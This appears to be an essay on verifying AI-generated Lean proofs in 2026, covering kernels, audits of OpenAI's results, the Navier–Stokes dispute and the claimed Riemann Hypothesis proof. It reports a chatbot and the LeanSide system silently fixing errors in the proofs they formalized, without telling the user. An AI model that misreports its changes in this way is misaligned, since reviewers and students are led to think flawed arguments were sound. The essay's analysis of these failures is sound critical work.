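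In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, blames the design of Lean's kernel. He objects to its built-in support for features such as recursive data types. Isabelle's developers derived these features from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Paulson compares that work to breaking rocks and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He also calls stored proofs dead weight, because he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

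That last point soon became weaker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI model specialized in security. They found several more, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that someone had offered as genuine, so they only partly answer Paulson, and his argument for a smaller kernel still stands.

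### Kernels with proofs of their own

In October, Lean began shipping with four additional kernels and a command that runs a project through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the most unusual one, con-leche. Claude wrote the program and a proof that it is consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean team.

The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. 0 does not equal 1 in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof that 0 equals 1, as long as set theory is consistent. Most mathematicians already rely on something close to that assumption. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large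 infinite sets. The added safety does not slow con-leche down, since it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so the reassurance is partly circular. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and a runtime bug caused the crash in the verified zlib library. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would now have to affect both languages for both kernels to accept an invalid proof. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

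### Eighteen assessments of OpenAI's August results

OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science on August 1. An internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) surveyed the reviews that one project had collected by August 27.

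The survey covers 18 assessments of the ten chapters and reports no confirmed substantive error in a main result. Every chapter has at least one assessment, but three have only one. The Sienickis warn that the 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers. They also acknowledge that they organized the review project and wrote part of the record themselves, so the survey is not an outside judgment.

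The reviewers varied in what they checked and how thoroughly. One recalculated the main constant in Chapter 1, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, but didn't rederive all the estimates behind it. Reviewers of Chapter 5 thought the proofs were very likely correct but questioned how OpenAI described the proofs' originality.

Chapter 8 proves an inequality about the volume of certain convex shapes. Neither reviewer found an error. One recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major ones because several steps were too compressed to check fully. The chapter's main result had a Lean proof without `sorry`, so if the Lean statement matches the one in the chapter, the inequality is true however compressed the written proof is. The second reviewer was asking for an argument that people can follow.

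These reviewers clearly kept reading after a certificate existed. But the survey's chapter-by-chapter summary mostly describes checks of the written mathematics. It doesn't mention a comparison with the Lean statement for any chapter, although the survey notes elsewhere that some reports addressed this. A short report on each Lean statement would probably have been more useful to someone who only wants to know whether the ten theorems are true.

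The most serious objection was the reviewers' own mistake. Chapter 6 is about playing many copies of a quantum game at once, and one of its conditions concerns the probability of failing a given copy. The manuscript writes failure as W̄ᵢ, the symbol for success with a bar on top. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about success. An early audit, to which the Sienickis contributed, reported an apparent error in the logic. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and they withdrew it after checking the typeset page.

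A certificate can help even a reviewer who doesn't fully trust it. If Lean has accepted the theorem, a reviewer who finds an apparent error in a central lemma has good reason to check their own copy of the lemma first. The lemma could still be wrong as written, because the Lean proof may not use it in that form.

Other mathematicians also tested the results by using them. Two groups used the method of Chapter 3 to construct further examples of an unusual kind of infinite group. Chapter 7 shows that a problem about lattices is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of n^(1/400). A later paper by Song raised the exponent to just under 1/8, which implies the Chapter 7 result if both papers define the problem in the same way. People have to understand a theorem to improve it, so follow-up work like this checks what the theorem means as well as whether it is true.

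### Compiling 13 million lines about Fermat

Anthropic's September formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was a test of what AI systems could do. The theorem itself was already accepted. Fukui recalls that Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, that the referee Nick Katz's questions exposed a gap, and that Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the formalization.

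In the November post on Xena, Buzzard describes putting the 13 million lines in a sandbox, in case the AI-written code did something harmful such as deleting files. His computer ran out of memory before it could compile them. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

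Anyone can rerun a certificate in principle, but here a leading expert couldn't do even the most mechanical check without equipment from the company whose work he was checking. This means that far fewer people can check a very large proof than can download its files, though it isn't a reason to doubt the result.

Others have already reused part of the code. *An asymptotic Jensen-Polya criterion for GRH* (2026) includes a Lean proof adapted from Anthropic's Fermat repository. The AI system AxiomProver needed this proof for its own formalization. This supports Buzzard's view that such code is robust enough to build on, at least for other AI systems.

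### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and the Lean version took another 17 hours. The certificate has about 230,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

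Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The day after the announcement, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were using Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way people can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on the same equations, had held back a result because Lean hadn't yet verified it.

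A certificate doesn't show how much a theorem matters, and opinions differed on this one. *Quanta* said it resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* objects that mathematicians expected the version with an outside force to be much easier than the one without, and found it less interesting.

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a different objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They compared OpenAI's written proof with the Lean proof and found two places where the two differ.

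One difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in Lemma 8.6, where the proof solves an equation for an unknown function φ in terms of a known function F. The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more about F. Both arguments sum infinitely many waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. The terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper and roughly like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in Lean, so both sums are finite and both arguments work.

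The other is an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of a velocity term, while the Lean version's also depends on how quickly that term changes from place to place. The paper also cites a published theorem for one step, where the Lean proof uses a more elementary argument instead.

Neither difference has to affect the final theorem. The kernel checked every step from Lean's own estimates to the conclusion, so those estimates were strong enough. The theorem would still be true if the paper's stronger estimates turned out to be false. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They argue that the certificate doesn't cover the written proof, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

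A small example in their paper shows how this happens. They gave a chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound. The students who used LeanSide had the same problem when the system corrected their mistakes without telling them.

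A mathematician who borrows the four-derivative estimate from the paper is relying on text that no machine has checked. OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which a referee could easily take to cover every lemma. If a journal did not review the written proof because of the certificate, it could publish a false lemma even though the theorem is true.

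Bastounis and colleagues also used AI to look for these differences. In both cases GPT-6 Astra answered in a little over three minutes, although they had told it which passage they suspected. They then had to check the findings by hand, which they call very time-consuming. They argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim is about the worst case and doesn't show how often translations of real papers go wrong.

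OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as a disagreement over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. This overstates the objection, because both examples concern intermediate estimates rather than the theorem itself.

### Buzzard's four questions

On November 12, Buzzard proposed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

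1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The last three catch different problems, though they sound alike. Code can compile while proving something other than the advertised theorem, and the comparator tool exists to catch this. Compiling also runs the author's code, which could interfere with the check. The safest method is to export the proof as plain data and have separate kernels check it.

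Anyone with a large enough computer can use software to answer the last three questions, but the first, fidelity, still needs a person to judge it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in one day

Eight days later, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, working with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a serious number theorist who works at Anthropic and is a junior fellow at Harvard. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

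Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines, but no written proof. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous, unreadable document.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct, and that the answer to all four of Buzzard's questions was yes. Much of the detail comes from Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who also edits a number theory journal, published each result as it arrived. Schiller's *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes a separate audit that took longer.

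| Check | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Sutherland, Schiller and dozens of others | No errors |
| List the axioms | Sutherland, Schiller | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the compiled Mathlib files with the official ones | Sutherland | Identical |
| Replay every file through Lean's own kernel | Sutherland | All accepted |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Sutherland | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
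| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Sutherland | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Check every compiled file with lean4lean | Sutherland | All accepted, five of them after he raised a limit on steps |
| Check the exported proof with con-ron | Lean and Mathlib communities | Accepted |
| Compare the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement | Sutherland, Lean and Mathlib communities | Identical, according to two separate tools |
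| Search the source for ways around the kernel | Schiller | None found |

Michael Rubinstein also ran the same checks as Sutherland and reported no errors, according to Fukui.

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche. When he updated his page that evening, Lean's kernel was still checking the exported proof. The joint statement the next day listed both the kernel and con-ron among the checkers that had accepted it.

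The checks were also less independent than their number suggests. Claude helped write the proof, wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, and ran Sutherland's checks through the programming tool Claude Code. But the result doesn't depend on trusting Claude, because people wrote Lean's official kernel and nanoda, and the dozens who rebuilt the proof all got the same exported file.

Less famous results may not attract this much checking. Fukui points out that a kernel would have returned the same result for an unknown author, but that dozens of people might not have lent that author their computers. In the same month, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a Navier–Stokes proof for the case without an outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared in November, nobody had independently rerun the checks, and the numerical part of the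 proof wasn't yet public.

### A statement that experts had already checked

The community could answer Buzzard's first question within a day because Mathlib already had a short formal statement.

It is the statement that if zeta equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall a "somewhat embarrassing episode" in which David Loeffler first announced the Lean statement without the condition that s isn't 1. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean's functions must return something for every input, and nobody knew what value Lean gave zeta there. The value came from earlier conventions, such as Lean's rule that 1/0 = 0, and nobody had chosen it.

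Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem in a discussion on Twitter. If the value were zero, then 1 would count as a zero whose real part isn't ½, and the formal statement would be false. Loeffler and Stoll calculated that the value is ½(γ − log 4π), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. This is about −0.98, so the original statement had been right by luck. The current version explicitly excludes 1.

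This mistake would have made the statement too strong, and a failed proof would probably have exposed it eventually. The episode is more useful as evidence of how the vetting worked. Two experts read a short statement in public and asked about an odd case, which Loeffler and Stoll settled well before there was a proof. Nobody could therefore have adjusted the wording to suit Alpöge's argument, so the statement had the independence that De Millo and colleagues asked for in 1979.

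According to Fukui, Sutherland added another check on the meaning by linking the theorem to inequalities about whole numbers that don't involve the zeta function. He did this through equivalences that others had formalized separately. In one of these inequalities, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, the divisors of n add up to at most Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) log Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + ½ + … + 1/n. For n = 2 the divisors add up to 3, and the bound is about 3.3. If Mathlib had defined the wrong zeta function, these equivalences would have been very hard to prove.

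The release also contained four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes zeta. These had no such history, and their formal statements came with the release. Comparing the proof with a copy of those statements confirms that it proves them, but somebody still has to read the statements to check that they express the intended theorems.

At least one reader has gone through the statements clause by clause. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows what would happen without each condition. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so replacing "greater than" with "at least" would make those statements false. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray notes that two short files contain everything the release claims. A careful person can read them in an afternoon,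 even though nobody will ever read the other 175,185.

### An empty condition inside the proof

One critic, Nielsen, examined the proof and thought it was worthless. A condition meant to describe a geometric property was defined as simply "true", so anything satisfied it. Nielsen concluded that the files proved only a tautology.

Eryk Schiller spent 52 hours building the files on a 20-core machine and then traced the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the final theorem depends on. The empty condition was there, as Nielsen had said, and the proof never used a more meaningful version of it.

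But this doesn't make the theorem wrong. Schiller gives the example of a proof that 5 = 2 + 3 that also records that "true" is true, which contributes nothing to the proof. An empty condition in a theorem's statement can make the claim vacuous, but inside a proof it is at worst useless, because the kernel still checks that the conclusion follows from everything else.

Nielsen responded to a suspicious definition as a good referee of an ordinary paper would. When the proof is certified, noticing such a definition helps explain how the argument works but is no longer evidence against the theorem. Reviewers who don't learn this difference will spend days on harmless oddities in proofs and leave new statements unread.

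Schiller says the audit examined only one of Nielsen's three main observations in the compiled proof, used a ready-made copy of Mathlib, and didn't repeat the checks with independent kernels. Schiller also doesn't claim to understand the mathematics.

### What people have read and rewritten since

When the communities certified the proof, nobody had written out the argument for human readers, and nobody, including Alpöge, is known to have understood all of it. Its certification therefore did not depend on anyone having read it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's process for awarding a prize is much slower, requiring publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

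On November 25, a rewrite of the proof appeared that proves the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which compares three versions of the proof, attributes the rewrite to Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Independent checks with six kernels finished the next day. Hales reports a smaller reduction for a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

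Explanations took longer, and the first ones had gaps. Fukui mentions a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to 13 assumptions it doesn't prove. Fukui also mentions a section-by-section reading by AI agents, which no person had refereed. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals included a proof that people can read.

A complete written proof of about 700 pages was ready by the end of the month. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics and does not use the Lean code. AI models helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking, and Baiying Liu thanks a colleague, Kaiwen Jin, for pointing out an error.

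Bastounis and colleagues' distinction applies here too. The Lean certificate guarantees the theorem but not these 700 pages, which could contain errors. A referee would have to read 70 pages an hour to finish them in the usual ten hours.

On November 29, Liu and the company AxiomMath released separate proofs that extend the Riemann result to the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. Both use the same general strategy as the Riemann proof but carry it out in quite different ways. These extensions came sooner than one would expect if nobody understood the argument, although with so much AI assistance it's hard to tell how much people themselves understand.
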